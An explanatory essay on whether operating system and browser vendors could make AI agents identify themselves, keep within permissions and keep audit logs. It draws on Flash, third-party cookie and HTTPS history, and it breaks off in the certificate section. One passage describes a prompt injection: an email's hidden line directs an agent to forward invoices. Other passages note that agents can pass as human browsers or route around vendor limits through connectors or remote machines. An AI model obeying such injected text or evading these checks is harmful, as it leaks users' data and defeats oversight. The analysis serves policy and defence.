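# Operating System and Browser Vendors as Enforcers of Rules for AI Agents

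## What operating systems and browsers control, and how AI agents reach a device

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions for a person or an organisation. Unlike a chatbot that only tells someone when a meeting is, an agent can open the calendar and move it. Agents became a mass-market consumer product in 2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists new personal agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI since the middle of the year.

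To act for its user, an AI agent needs access to that person's files, accounts and apps, and much of that access depends on software from a few companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most personal computers and phones, and they and the much smaller Mozilla make the best-known browsers. These platform vendors have long changed what other companies' software may do. For example, they removed plug-ins such as Flash from browsers and pushed most websites to encrypt their connections. They could do this because their software is a chokepoint, a place that much activity must pass through and where whoever controls it can set conditions.

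Operating system and browser vendors might also require AI agents to identify themselves, stay within their users' permission and leave a record. Whether that would work depends partly on the tools the vendors have and partly on whether a given agent passes through their software at all.

### Between a program and the user's data

An operating system is the software that runs a device and every other program on it. A program has to request access from the operating system to open a file, switch on the camera or send data over the network, and the operating system can refuse. This ability to refuse gives a platform vendor nearly all of its power over other people's software.

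Its most basic use is to isolate programs from one another. The operating system gives each running program its own memory and stops other programs from reading it. Phones isolate apps further. Android gives every app a separate user account, so rules meant to protect people who shared a computer now protect apps from one another, and iOS confines each app to a "sandbox" with its own files. Desktop systems originally gave a program all the powers of the person who launched it, so a downloaded game could read that person's tax return. Apple and Microsoft have since added barriers, but a typical desktop program can still reach far more than a phone app can.

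The operating system can also check a program's digital signature before running it. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the program. A valid signature shows who published the software and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the software behaves well. An iPhone runs only code whose signature meets Apple's rules. macOS and Windows warn about unsigned downloads or block them, though a determined user can usually bypass these protections.

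A permission lets a program reach certain data or functions, such as the user's location or contacts, and is enforced by the operating system or browser. The user usually grants or denies it in a pop-up. For some sensitive functions, an app can't ask the user unless the vendor has first given it an entitlement. The default, which is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing, also matters a lot because many people never change it.

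Vendors can change all of this after the sale through updates, but updates reach some devices faster than others. According to Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*, iOS 26.6 alone accounted for 56.61% of iOS use in September 2026, while the leading Android version accounted for 37.99% of Android use. Windows 10, which Microsoft no longer supports, still had 27.83% of Windows desktops, and a new rule for agents would probably reach those machines late or never.

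The browser does the same for websites. It asks the user before letting a site use the camera, and it updates itself, usually without the user noticing. It also keeps sites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin combines a protocol, a host name and a port number, so a shop's site and a mail site have different origins. Code from one origin can't read the pages or stored data of another, so the shop can't read the mail open in the next tab.

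### Why an agent strains this design

Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies* retells an argument by Alex Komoroske, a former Google and Stripe executive, about the drawbacks of isolating apps. He argues that a system can safely combine only two of three things designers want: sensitive data, network access and untrusted code (code from developers the user doesn't know). With all three, the code could copy the data and send it anywhere. So designers isolate each app, and a user who wants an app to do something useful with private data has to trust it completely. Giving an app permission to look at photos means, in practice, trusting whoever controls the app, for any purpose and with no end date.

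Suppose Maria, who runs a small firm, asks her agent to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to Friday. The agent needs her calendar, the email thread in which the supplier mentioned being free on Friday, and a way to send a reply. Isolation deliberately keeps these apart, but the agent is useful only if it can use them together. The agent also needs network access, since the AI model usually runs on a distant server.

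Komoroske's remaining ingredient is untrusted code. Maria may well trust the company behind her agent, but the agent reads text from strangers, and a language model can mistake that text for an instruction, a problem engineers call prompt injection. If the supplier's email contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices, the email acts as untrusted code inside a program that has access to both the data and the network. All three ingredients are then present, and a signature check won't detect the attack because nobody has altered the agent.

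The easiest solution is to keep everything with one company. Techdirt warns that an assistant that sees calendar, mail and documents together will outperform one that sees only some of them, so data will flow to whichever company already has the most. Colville's account of the 2026 products fits that prediction. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's assistants draw on products their makers already own, and the inventory has 29 entries for Google, from Gmail to Maps, and 18 for Microsoft.

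Komoroske would rather attach the rules to the data than to the app. Maria's calendar might carry a rule that software may analyse it but never transmit it. A sealed area of the chip would enforce the rule and supply attestation, a signed statement about what software is running. Readers of the Techdirt article raised good objections. One argued that whoever physically holds a machine can tamper with the hardware, that the record of Intel's version is mostly vulnerabilities, and that the scheme gives control to the few companies whose keys the chips accept. Another disputed the history, saying that Android's isolation of apps comes from the old Unix practice of separate user accounts and draws little from a 1990s browser. That is probably right, but the argument about the three ingredients doesn't depend on who isolated apps first.

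### The routes an agent can take

The simplest way for an agent to move Maria's meeting is to send the request directly to the calendar service. Many services offer a programming interface, a set of commands through which one program can operate another, and a connector is an adapter that lets an agent use it. Maria signs in once and approves the link. The calendar company then issues a token, a string of characters that gives the agent limited access, and from then on the agent's server sends commands to the calendar's server. Her laptop's operating system takes no part in the exchange and can't block it. If she uses Google Calendar or Outlook, Google or Microsoft handles the commands as the owner of the calendar service, and would do so even if she used Firefox on a Mac. Apple's App Intents is a local variant that lets an app on the device offer actions to Siri and Apple's automation tools,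 and every call goes through the operating system.

If the calendar has no connector, the agent can work the screen as a person would, which the industry calls computer use. The agent takes a screenshot or reads a structured list of the buttons and text fields from the accessibility interface, the system functions that let assistive technology, such as a screen reader for blind people, read and operate other programs. Then it sends clicks and keystrokes. The operating system supplies the screenshot and the list and delivers the clicks, so its vendor can restrict this method. Vendors differ in how they do so. macOS asks the user first, Windows has traditionally let ordinary programs operate one another without asking, and iOS has long prevented other companies' apps from doing it. On all three, the operating system handles a click at a certain point on the screen. It has no record that the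 click meant "move the meeting", and the calendar will normally treat the click as Maria's own.

If Maria's calendar is a web page, the agent can run in the browser. One way is as an extension, an add-on that can read and change pages on many sites if the user agrees. An extension can see her mail and calendar tabs at once, which the same-origin policy prevents any website from doing. The browser vendor has strong control over extensions because it decides what powers they can request and usually runs the store that distributes them. An agent built into the browser has at least as much access and doesn't need to be listed in a store. The vendor can also restrict this agent, but it is then supervising its own product.

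Agents that programmers use often work through the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. The agent types a command to find the calendar file or to call the calendar's programming interface, and the operating system runs it with the permissions of Maria's account. The vendor keeps some low-level control, because the operating system still decides which files the account may open, but it mostly has no way to distinguish the agent's commands from Maria's. A permission she once gave the text window can extend to whatever runs inside it.

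Finally, the provider can run the agent on a remote machine in a data centre instead of on Maria's device. The agent then uses a browser on that machine, in which Maria has signed in to her calendar, and her laptop shows little more than the conversation. The company that made her operating system can't observe or block what the remote browser does. The agent's actions still pass through the calendar service and the data centre owner's machines.

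### Who holds how much of the market

When an agent's route crosses the user's device, a vendor's reach depends on how many people use its software. Galov's figures come from StatCounter, which estimates shares from page views. For browsers, TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) and *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) use data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web. Both count only the requests that Cloudflare classifies as human.

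| Market | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop operating systems, September 2026 | Windows 76.4%, Apple 16.8%, Linux 4.5%, ChromeOS 2.3% | Galov |
| Phone operating systems, September 2026 | Android 69.2%, iOS 30.8% | Galov |
| Browsers on all devices, July to September 2026 | Chrome 68.6%, Safari 17.8%, Edge 6.9%, Firefox 3.7% | TechnologyChecker, TechnologyChecker |

Chrome's share is almost the same on phones and desktops, but *Safari Market Share Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) puts Safari at 26.5% of mobile traffic and 6.8% of desktop traffic. Cloudflare (2025) found that Chrome leads on every platform except iOS, where Safari is first.

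These figures are estimates, and some are less reliable than their decimals suggest, though the discrepancies don't change who leads. In mid-2026 StatCounter briefly classified a large share of desktop traffic as "Unknown", which made Windows appear to drop below 60% until the company corrected the error. Cloudflare's 2025 data, reported by 9to5Mac, put iOS at 35% of mobile traffic, a few points above StatCounter's later figure. Firefox had 7.4% of desktop traffic in TechnologyChecker's third-quarter data, but *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) reports 5.64% for November, up from 4.26% a year earlier.

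Another weakness is that the method relies on each browser to identify itself in the user-agent header, a line of text sent with a web request, as Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* explains. A program can put any text there. An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome will identify itself as Chrome and may also pass for a person. Bots of all kinds rose from 33.44% to 39.75% of Cloudflare's requests during September 2026, and TechnologyChecker notes that the traffic still classed as human also changed.

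A browser's engine turns a site's code into a page and enforces much of the isolation between sites. Mozilla (2026) counts three major engines, down from five in 2013: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and its own Gecko. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi, Arc, Dia and Samsung Internet as browsers that use Blink, besides Chrome. TinyFish's *dead engines stay dead* puts Blink at close to 80% of the market without showing how it reached that figure. The figure is plausible, since Chrome and Edge alone account for 75.5% of human traffic. But it may be a little high, because Cloudflare's quarterly report counts Chrome on the iPhone as Chrome, while Mozilla notes that companies have to use WebKit to build on iOS (European law now obliges Apple to allow exceptions).

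Google also has less control over Blink than over Chrome, because Blink's code is open. Microsoft or a start-up can take the code and change the parts it dislikes, and an AI company that builds its own browser this way becomes a browser vendor itself. A rule about agents inside browsers would therefore depend mainly on Google, a rule about desktop computer use mainly on Microsoft, and a rule for phones on both Google and Apple.

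### Identity, permission and audit

What would the rules require? Maria's errand is enough to define them.

The identity norm is that others can find out whose agent they are dealing with. When the request to move the meeting arrives, the calendar service should be able to tell that an agent sent it, which company runs the agent and that it acts for Maria. A user-agent header could provide this information, but the service would have to trust that it was true. A stronger method would be for the agent to sign its requests, much as a developer signs an app.

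The permission norm is that the agent touches only what Maria has allowed. For this errand, that might mean reading one email thread, changing one calendar entry and sending one reply. Operating systems today usually enforce much coarser permissions. Tapping "allow" when an app asks for the calendar typically gives it access to every entry until the user revokes it. An agent can therefore stay within the system's permissions and still do much more than Maria meant to allow.

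The audit norm is that someone can establish afterwards what the agent did. It requires an audit log, a record of who did what and on whose authority. In Maria's case, the log would show which messages the agent read, the old and new times of the meeting, the text of the reply, and the instruction that prompted these actions.

An agent can meet one of these norms and fail another. It might identify itself correctly and still read the payroll. The norms also depend on each other. Suppose the supplier turns up on Thursday after all, and the calendar's history shows only that "Maria" moved the meeting. The change was logged, but because the agent didn't identify itself, anyone reading the log would wrongly blame Maria.

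### When a private company makes a good enforcer

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines legal liability for private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve a fraudulent client's books is a standard example. An operating system vendor withholds cooperation in the same sense when it refuses to run a program or pass along its clicks. Kraakman was writing about legal duties, though, whereas platform vendors have mostly acted on their own initiative. Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability to succeed.

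One condition is that the misconduct is serious and that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it. If a well-known company's agent reads mail that Maria never gave it access to, a regulator can fine the company, so there is little need to enlist Apple. The condition is more likely to hold when an agent's operator is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. It also holds when nobody can trace what happened, which is a reason to start with identity and audit, since without them regulators can't tell whom to punish with even ordinary penalties.

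Vendors' private incentives to control access to the device must also be missing or too weak. Vendors already have some incentive, because customers blame the phone when an app steals from them. That incentive is weaker when the agent belongs to the vendor. Google, for example, has less commercial reason to restrict its own assistant than to police another developer's extension.

Reliability is the hardest condition to meet here, because the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences and the alternatives on the market. Apple can stop one iPhone app from pressing another's buttons, but the developer can then switch to a connector or a remote machine and move the meeting anyway. Similarly, Microsoft's three-quarters share of the world's desktops gives it no control over a browser in somebody's data centre. Vendors are much better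 placed to prevent harms that require the device itself, such as reading files that exist only on Maria's laptop. Vendors may also be unwilling to act. Gilson (1990), applying the gatekeeper approach to lawyers, asked whether they would want the role and whether their clients would allow it. The question about clients applies well to vendors, since people who depend on an agent may leave a vendor that severely restricts it.

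Kraakman's remaining condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. An operating system can easily detect that one program is clicking inside another, but detecting that Maria wanted only this one meeting moved is much harder. Enforcement mistakes also do harm. A blind person's screen reader uses the accessibility interface much as an agent does, so a vendor that blocked the technique outright would lock that person out of the computer.

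## How browser makers remove a technology: plug-ins and third-party cookies

A deprecation is the announced, staged withdrawal of support for a technology. Between 2013 and 2021, browser vendors used deprecations to remove plug-ins, including one that most Chrome users had encountered daily. Google tried the same approach on third-party cookies, the main tool for tracking people across websites, and gave up after five years. Vendors would probably use similar methods on AI agents, so it matters why the outcomes differed.

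### The plug-ins

A plug-in is a separate program that runs inside a web page and does something the browser can't do itself, which once included playing video. Many plug-ins used a 1990s interface called NPAPI, the Netscape Plug-in API. The best-known plug-in was Adobe Flash, which ran videos, games and animated ads. Chrome came with its own copy of Flash that didn't use NPAPI, so Google could remove NPAPI first and deal with Flash later.

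Security was a large part of the motive for removing plug-ins. In Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), Google blamed NPAPI's old design for many of Chrome's crashes, hangs and security incidents. Flash was a favourite target of criminals. Recorded Future, a security company, found that eight of the ten most exploited software flaws in 2015 were in Flash.

### From counting users to deleting code

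Google started by measuring how much people used plug-ins. In September 2013, anonymous Chrome statistics showed that only six NPAPI plug-ins had been used by more than 5% of users in the previous month. Schuh (2014) gave updated figures in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*.

| Share of Chrome users who launched it that month | Silverlight | Unity | Google Earth | Java | Google Talk | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
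| September 2013 | 15% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 6% |
| May 2014 | 13.3% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| October 2014 | 11% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 7% | 3% |

Google measured Flash use by the share of desktop Chrome users who loaded at least one page containing Flash on a given day, according to *Flash Usage Trends* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that this share fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in July 2017. The Loop's *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today* (2018) cites a figure of under 8% for early 2018 from Parisa Tabriz, a Google engineering director. The survey company W3Techs, which counts websites rather than users, also found a decline, from 28.5% of sites in 2011 to 4.9% in April 2018, according to Slashdot's *4.9% of Websites Use Flash, Down From 28.5% in 2011*.

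The next step was to announce a date. Google expected to finish removing NPAPI before the end of 2014, depending on usage and feedback, but finished in September 2015. Flash had a firmer date because its owner set it. In July 2017, Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* committed the company to stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020, a plan made with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Chrome had already been restricting Flash for about two years, so the announcement mostly gave the remaining developers a deadline.

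Google directed its early warnings at developers. From the day of the NPAPI announcement, the Chrome Web Store accepted no new apps or extensions that used the interface, and it later hid existing ones from search results. Users mostly got warnings near the end. From May 2020, Chrome's request for permission to run Flash included a line about support ending that December.

In January 2014, Chrome began blocking NPAPI plug-ins until the user clicked to run them. It temporarily exempted the popular ones in the table, apart from Java, which Google already blocked for security reasons. Chromium's *NPAPI deprecation* guide told developers that the exemptions depended entirely on usage and that no other plug-in could apply for one. Two of the five exempt plug-ins were Google's own, though both also qualified on usage. In mid-2014, Google made the block harder to get around. Chrome now showed a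 puzzle piece in place of the plug-in, and the user had to right-click it or find a small icon in the address bar. The guide stated that the purpose was to discourage developers from using NPAPI, and Google was counting on inconvenienced users to complain to those developers.

Google introduced the click for Flash much more gradually. Chrome scores how much each person uses each site, and in January 2017 it asked for permission only on sites that scored below 1. Chromium's *Flash Roadmap* describes a plan to raise this threshold, doubling it in most months, until it reached 100 in October and every Flash site needed an initial permission. People therefore saw the prompt first on the sites they used least. Google also tested each increase on a fraction of users. At one point, 87.5% had a threshold of 4 and 12.5% had a threshold of 8, which let engineers compare the two groups before going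 further.

Much of the decline required nothing from users. Google said in 2016 that more than 90% of Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes for purposes such as page analytics (quoted in MacSurfer's *Chrome to block Flash for analytics as of September*). Chrome 53 blocked most of this invisible content. Chrome 54 replaced old Flash versions of embedded YouTube videos with modern ones, which fixed thousands of pages whose owners would never have updated them. From Chrome 55, the browser stopped reporting Flash as available to websites unless the user had allowed it, so sites with both a Flash version and a modern version would send the modern one.

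Google then turned plug-ins off by default. In April 2015, Chrome 42 began treating NPAPI plug-ins as if the user had never installed them, and websites could no longer detect them. Chrome 76 did much the same for Flash in July 2019. Users could still turn Flash on in the settings, but they had to approve each site again after every restart.

Businesses got a temporary exception because many depended on internal tools that nobody had rewritten, such as a training course in Flash or a payroll system in Java. Company administrators could turn NPAPI back on until September 2015, and advanced users could do so through a hidden setting. The exception for Flash lasted until support ended, but Google narrowed it in August 2020. Administrators could no longer approve Flash for all sites with a single wildcard and had to list each address, which forced them to find out where their companies still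 used it.

Finally, Google deleted the code, removing NPAPI in Chrome 45 and Flash in Chrome 88, in January 2021. Adobe had also prepared for people who kept an old browser. According to its end-of-life page, it blocked Flash content from running in Flash Player from 12 January 2021. Google also marked the player as out of date, which blocked it in older versions of Chrome. Companies that still needed Flash could buy support from Harman, which the Chromium project recommended to administrators.

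### What replaced plug-ins, and what people lost

By the time Google removed each plug-in function, the browser could usually do the job itself. HTML5, the modern version of the language used to write web pages, plays video and audio. Encrypted Media Extensions handle copy-protected films, which had been the main reason to install Silverlight. WebRTC covers video calls and WebGL covers 3D graphics. For games, Google recommended Native Client, its own technology for running fast programs in Chrome, but later dropped it in favour of WebAssembly, a standard that all major browsers support.

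Advertisers used tiny Flash items, 5 by 5 pixels or smaller, to check whether an ad was visible on the screen. Chrome 51 gave them a built-in way to do this, and Google waited two more versions before blocking the Flash items. For about another year, it exempted items that a site hosted itself, to give small developers time to switch.

The substitutes still left gaps. Google removed NPAPI from Chrome for Linux in April 2014, more than a year before it did so on other systems. In the discussion thread *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April* (2014), one user complained of losing Java games, a cloud gaming service and copy-protected video, and concluded that switching to Firefox was a better idea. Switching was possible because Firefox supported NPAPI for roughly another three years. Companies built on Flash lost more. In another thread, *Intent to implement* (2016),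 Ruben Gerlach of a games company that relied on Adobe's technology asked whether Google meant to eradicate Flash. Google did intend to, and the company had about four and a half years to adapt.

Games and animations whose creators had moved on were the hardest to save because nobody was left to convert them. Data Horde, a site about digital preservation, directed people to Ruffle and Flashpoint, two volunteer projects that keep old Flash work playable. Google's usage figures could not reflect this kind of loss, because a cartoon that a few hundred people open each year hardly affects the share of users who encounter Flash on a given day.

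Recorded Future found that only three of the ten most exploited flaws in 2017 were in Flash, down from eight in 2015. The other seven were in Microsoft products, so criminals had partly moved to other targets. Still, Recorded Future attributed much of the shift to Flash's decline and noted that Chrome, which about 60% of users then ran, blocked Flash by default.

### The plan to end third-party cookies

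A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser and gets back on the next visit. A first-party cookie comes from the site the user is visiting and might keep her logged in. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose content appears on the page, often an advertising firm. If Maria reads a newspaper online and then looks at office chairs in an online shop, and both sites carry ads from the same firm, the firm can use its cookie to recognise her browser on both. It can then show her ads for chairs the next time she reads the newspaper.

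In August 2019, Google launched the Privacy Sandbox, a project to develop replacements for this kind of tracking. The browser would handle the sensitive data itself and release only limited information. With Topics, for example, Chrome would infer a few broad interests from the user's browsing history and share some of them with advertisers, occasionally mixing in random ones. Protected Audience would let the browser run the auction for an ad space, so the shop could still advertise chairs to Maria without an ad firm tracking her across the web. Attribution Reporting would send advertisers delayed or deliberately imprecise reports on whether their ads led to sales.

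In Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020), published on 14 January, Google said it intended to phase out third-party cookies within two years, once the replacements met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers and it had tools to counter workarounds. It cited Flash and NPAPI as proof that the industry could manage such a change. Those precedents were weaker than Google implied, because a large part of the advertising industry made money from the tracking Google proposed to limit, while almost nobody had made money from plug-ins' insecurity.

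Google also competed in that industry, and in January 2021 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation. In the decision that later closed the case, CMA (2025) explained its concern that Google could take tracking away from rival ad firms while keeping it for itself. The CMA was also concerned that moving advertising functions into Chrome would let Google favour its own ad business in ways outsiders couldn't check, and that Chrome's users might have little real choice over how advertisers used their data.

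The CMA thought Google's announcements were likely to be an abuse of its dominant position even before it had changed the browser, because they left publishers and ad firms unsure what would replace cookies. Announcing a date is a routine step in a deprecation, so this was an important difference from the plug-in campaigns. A dominant vendor that competes with the companies it regulates can face legal trouble before it blocks anything.

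Google offered commitments in June 2021 and improved them that November, and the CMA accepted them on 11 February 2022 without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google promised to consult other companies, to involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, and not to discriminate against rivals. It also agreed to limit its own advertising businesses' use of data once the cookies were gone. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* page records that Google filed regular progress reports and that ING Bank acted as monitoring trustee for the rules on data and discrimination, with a separate technical expert to help it follow the data. The CMA also published instructions to ad firms for testing the replacements, so that their results would be comparable.

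Google postponed the end of third-party cookies in June 2021 to late 2023, in July 2022 to the second half of 2024, and in April 2024 to early 2025. The NPAPI removal also ran about nine months late, but Chrome kept tightening its restrictions on the plug-ins during the delay. By contrast, almost every Chrome user had the same default setting for third-party cookies in early 2024 as in 2020.

The exception was a test that began in January 2024, when Google switched off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users so that ad firms could compare ads in those browsers with ads elsewhere. In Google's own results, as PPC Land reports them, publishers' revenue per ad shown was 27% lower on Google Ad Manager and 15% lower on AdSense when the new tools replaced cookies. Advertisers spent 14% less through Google's tool for large buyers and 11% less through Google Ads. The CMA concluded that the tools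 made up for some of the damage but left publishers materially worse off. The test may overstate the losses from a full switch, because cookies still worked in nearly every other Chrome browser and ad firms had little reason to put serious effort into the replacements.

### The retreat

On 22 July 2024, Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies and proposed asking each Chrome user whether to keep them. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, indicated that it still had concerns, presumably because a prompt in the world's most popular browser could still cut off a lot of tracking. AdExchanger described Britain's privacy regulator as "far from enthused" that the cookies would stay.

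On 22 April 2025, Google dropped the prompt as well. Chrome would keep third-party cookies without asking users about them, though users could still block them in settings, as they could before the project started. Two weeks later, Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed this, partly because they feared Google might later change its mind. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on a plan that no longer existed, and it released Google on 17 October 2025. James Rosewell of Movement for an Open Web, the advocacy group whose complaint started the case, called the decision "a victory for the Open Web" in an email to MediaPost, quoted in *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

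On the same day, Google retired most of the replacements. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, cited their low adoption and listed ten, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting. Google kept a few, including CHIPS, which lets a site mark a third-party cookie so that the browser stores it separately for each site the user visits. Google also restored third-party cookies for the people in the 1% test. Lin (2025), in *PSA*, expected the restoration to finish by the end of the year, with a banner telling users about the change.

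In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on adoption. They used an automated copy of Chrome to visit the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026, accepted cookie banners where they could, and recorded which of the new tools each page used. CHIPS appeared on about half of the sites. Topics and Attribution Reporting each appeared on roughly a fifth, but Protected Audience fell from about 8% to almost nothing. Of the 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last. Google's own advertising platform, DoubleClick, was the largest user at the start but declined the most steeply, and by the end it used only CHIPS.

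Grib and colleagues conclude that the industry was abandoning the tools well before Google retired them. That is correct, but their measurements began two months after Google announced in July 2024 that cookies would stay. From then on, a company that adopted Topics was investing in a worse version of something it already had. According to PPC Land's account of Google's report for early 2025, ad firms had already paused their testing and wanted stronger reasons to invest again, but this was also after the July announcement. The data therefore can't show whether the replacements would have caught on under a firm deadline. Flash developers moved to HTML5 partly because they believed Flash was going away, whereas an ad firm could reasonably doubt that cookies would go away after Google had postponed their removal three times.

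### Safari and Firefox

Apple and Mozilla had no such difficulty. In 2017 Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which limits cross-site tracking in Safari, and by March 2020 Safari blocked third-party cookies completely. Firefox started by blocking cookies from known trackers and then moved to partitioning, which Grib and colleagues say became the default in 2021. Under partitioning, a third party can still set cookies, but Firefox stores them separately for each site the user visits. If the same ad company serves both the newspaper and the shop, it gets a different cookie on each site and can't tell that both visits were Maria's.

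They also ran their test in Firefox, where every third-party cookie was partitioned. In Chrome, third parties still set ordinary cookies, which work across sites, on about 70% of sites. Many of the pages were the same in both browsers, as were the ad firms, so the difference came from the browser's default.

Google had argued that blocking cookies outright would push ad firms towards fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser from details such as its screen size, fonts and IP address. The worry was reasonable, since fingerprinting is harder for users to notice or refuse. But Google's more cautious approach protected Chrome's users from neither third-party cookies nor fingerprinting. Google also dropped a plan to hide IP addresses, and the CMA noted that dropping it would let ad firms rebuild some cross-site tracking even for people who had turned third-party cookies off.

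Apple and Mozilla could act partly because they had less to lose. Apple makes most of its money from devices, and neither company had a large advertising business that relied on third-party cookies. Neither had to satisfy the CMA, whose case rested on Google's likely dominance among browsers. Their decisions also had smaller effects, protecting their own users without ending third-party cookies. Safari and Firefox together have less than a quarter of human web traffic, according to TechnologyChecker's 2026 figures, so ad firms could lose those users' cookies and keep using Chrome's.

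### Five conditions for success

These cases suggest five conditions under which a vendor can end a technology or, more generally, change how other companies' software behaves. First, most use of the technology passes through the vendor's product. Second, a working substitute exists. Third, rival vendors move together, so users and developers can't avoid the change by switching. Fourth, the vendor can measure compliance. Fifth, the change doesn't threaten the vendor's own revenue, and no regulator obstructs it.

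| Condition | NPAPI in Chrome | Flash | Cookies in Chrome | Cookies in Safari and Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use passes through the vendor | Partly | Yes, for the vendors jointly | Yes | No |
| Working substitute | Mostly | Mostly | Weaker than cookies | None comparable |
| Rivals move together | Partly | Yes | Rivals had already moved | No, Chrome did not follow |
| Measurable compliance | Yes | Yes | For cookies, but poorly for tracking | For cookies, but poorly for tracking |
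| No obstacle from revenue or a regulator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Removed in 2015 | Removed by January 2021 | Abandoned in 2025 | Blocked or partitioned, but only in those browsers |

Flash met all the conditions at least approximately, and browser makers removed it on schedule. Vendors coordinated especially closely. iPhones had never supported Flash, and Apple had stopped installing it on new Macs in 2010, as IT World Canada recounts. Safari dropped it in September 2020, and Firefox removed it in the same month as Chrome, with no setting to bring it back. Mozilla's *End of support for Adobe Flash*, a help page for Firefox users, said that no other browser would still run Flash.

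The removal of NPAPI shows that a large enough browser vendor can make a technology not worth maintaining, even if a smaller rival supports it for a while longer. Firefox supported NPAPI for about eighteen months after Chrome had removed it everywhere, and some Chrome users probably switched. But a developer who kept an NPAPI plug-in would have lost everyone still using Chrome, and had never had users on phones because mobile browsers didn't support the interface.

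The cookie plan failed on the second and fifth conditions, and their effects are hard to separate. Better replacements might have satisfied the CMA sooner, and a Google without an advertising business would have had no competition case to answer. Apple's experience suggests that the fifth condition mattered more, because Apple blocked third-party cookies without giving ad firms anything close to a full substitute. It could impose losses on other companies because it didn't share them and the CMA wasn't supervising it. However, this is only one comparison, and Apple might have met more resistance if Safari had had Chrome's market share.

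Google's advertising business complicated its plan to remove third-party cookies in two ways. Its own tests showed that advertisers spent less through its platforms without the cookies, which gave it a reason to hesitate. Rivals also suspected that Google would gain an advantage because it could still learn a lot about people from Search and YouTube, and their suspicion led the regulator to get involved. Removing the cookies could have both effects, by shrinking the whole market while increasing Google's share of it. Google, Microsoft and Apple would have a similar conflict of interest with agents, because each would be making rules for products that compete with its own assistant.

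Success was easier to measure for plug-ins than for third-party cookies. The whole aim with Flash was to get rid of it, and Chrome either loads Flash or doesn't. The aim with cookies was to reduce tracking, which a browser can't measure by counting cookies because ad firms can switch to fingerprinting. A rule that agents must identify themselves would have a similar problem, since a browser vendor could count the agents that announce themselves but would miss those posing as human users.

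The first condition is also harder to meet for agents. A plug-in can't run without a browser, but an agent that loses access to Chrome can often use a connector or a browser on a remote machine. A vendor can remove a technology on its own by deleting its own code, but rules that make agents identify themselves or keep records, such as audit logs, require other companies to build something new. Enforcing such rules is closer to what browser vendors did when they pushed websites to adopt encryption and publicly logged certificates.

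## How browsers made encryption and public certificate logs compulsory

In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Chrome used an encrypted connection. By about 2020, nearly all did, and Chrome accepted new website certificates only if they came with proof that they had been submitted to public logs. Website owners and certificate issuers made most of these changes. Browser vendors didn't control either group, but they decided which connections their browsers would accept or warn about.

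### What a certificate proves

Browsers fetch web pages using a protocol called HTTP, or its encrypted version, HTTPS. Encryption alone wouldn't protect Maria if she opened her bank's website on a café's Wi-Fi, because someone who controlled the network could pose as the bank, and her browser would encrypt her password and send it to them.

A certificate closes this gap. It is a small file that links a domain name to a public key, signed by a certification authority (CA), an organisation that has checked that the applicant controls the name. At the start of a connection, the site signs part of the exchange with the matching secret key, which an impostor can't do.

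For most certificates, the CA automatically checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It picks a random code, which the applicant has to place on the website or in the domain's address records. A valid certificate therefore shows that Maria has reached whoever controls that domain, but not that they are honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of the bank's name can get a valid certificate for it.

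To decide which CAs to trust, the browser relies on a list of approved ones. *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list* (MK, 2026) puts their number at roughly a hundred worldwide. Each CA keeps a root key locked away and uses it to approve intermediate keys, which sign websites' certificates. The browser follows the signatures up from the website until it reaches a root on its list. With few exceptions, any listed CA can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless CA endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

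### Power without a contract

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, the rules and staff through which a vendor decides which CAs belong on its list. CAs have to pass regular audits, follow industry rules called the Baseline Requirements and explain their mistakes in public. Google also applies a broader test, described in its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. This gives Google a lot of discretion, although European law now limits how much browsers have over one class of certificates.

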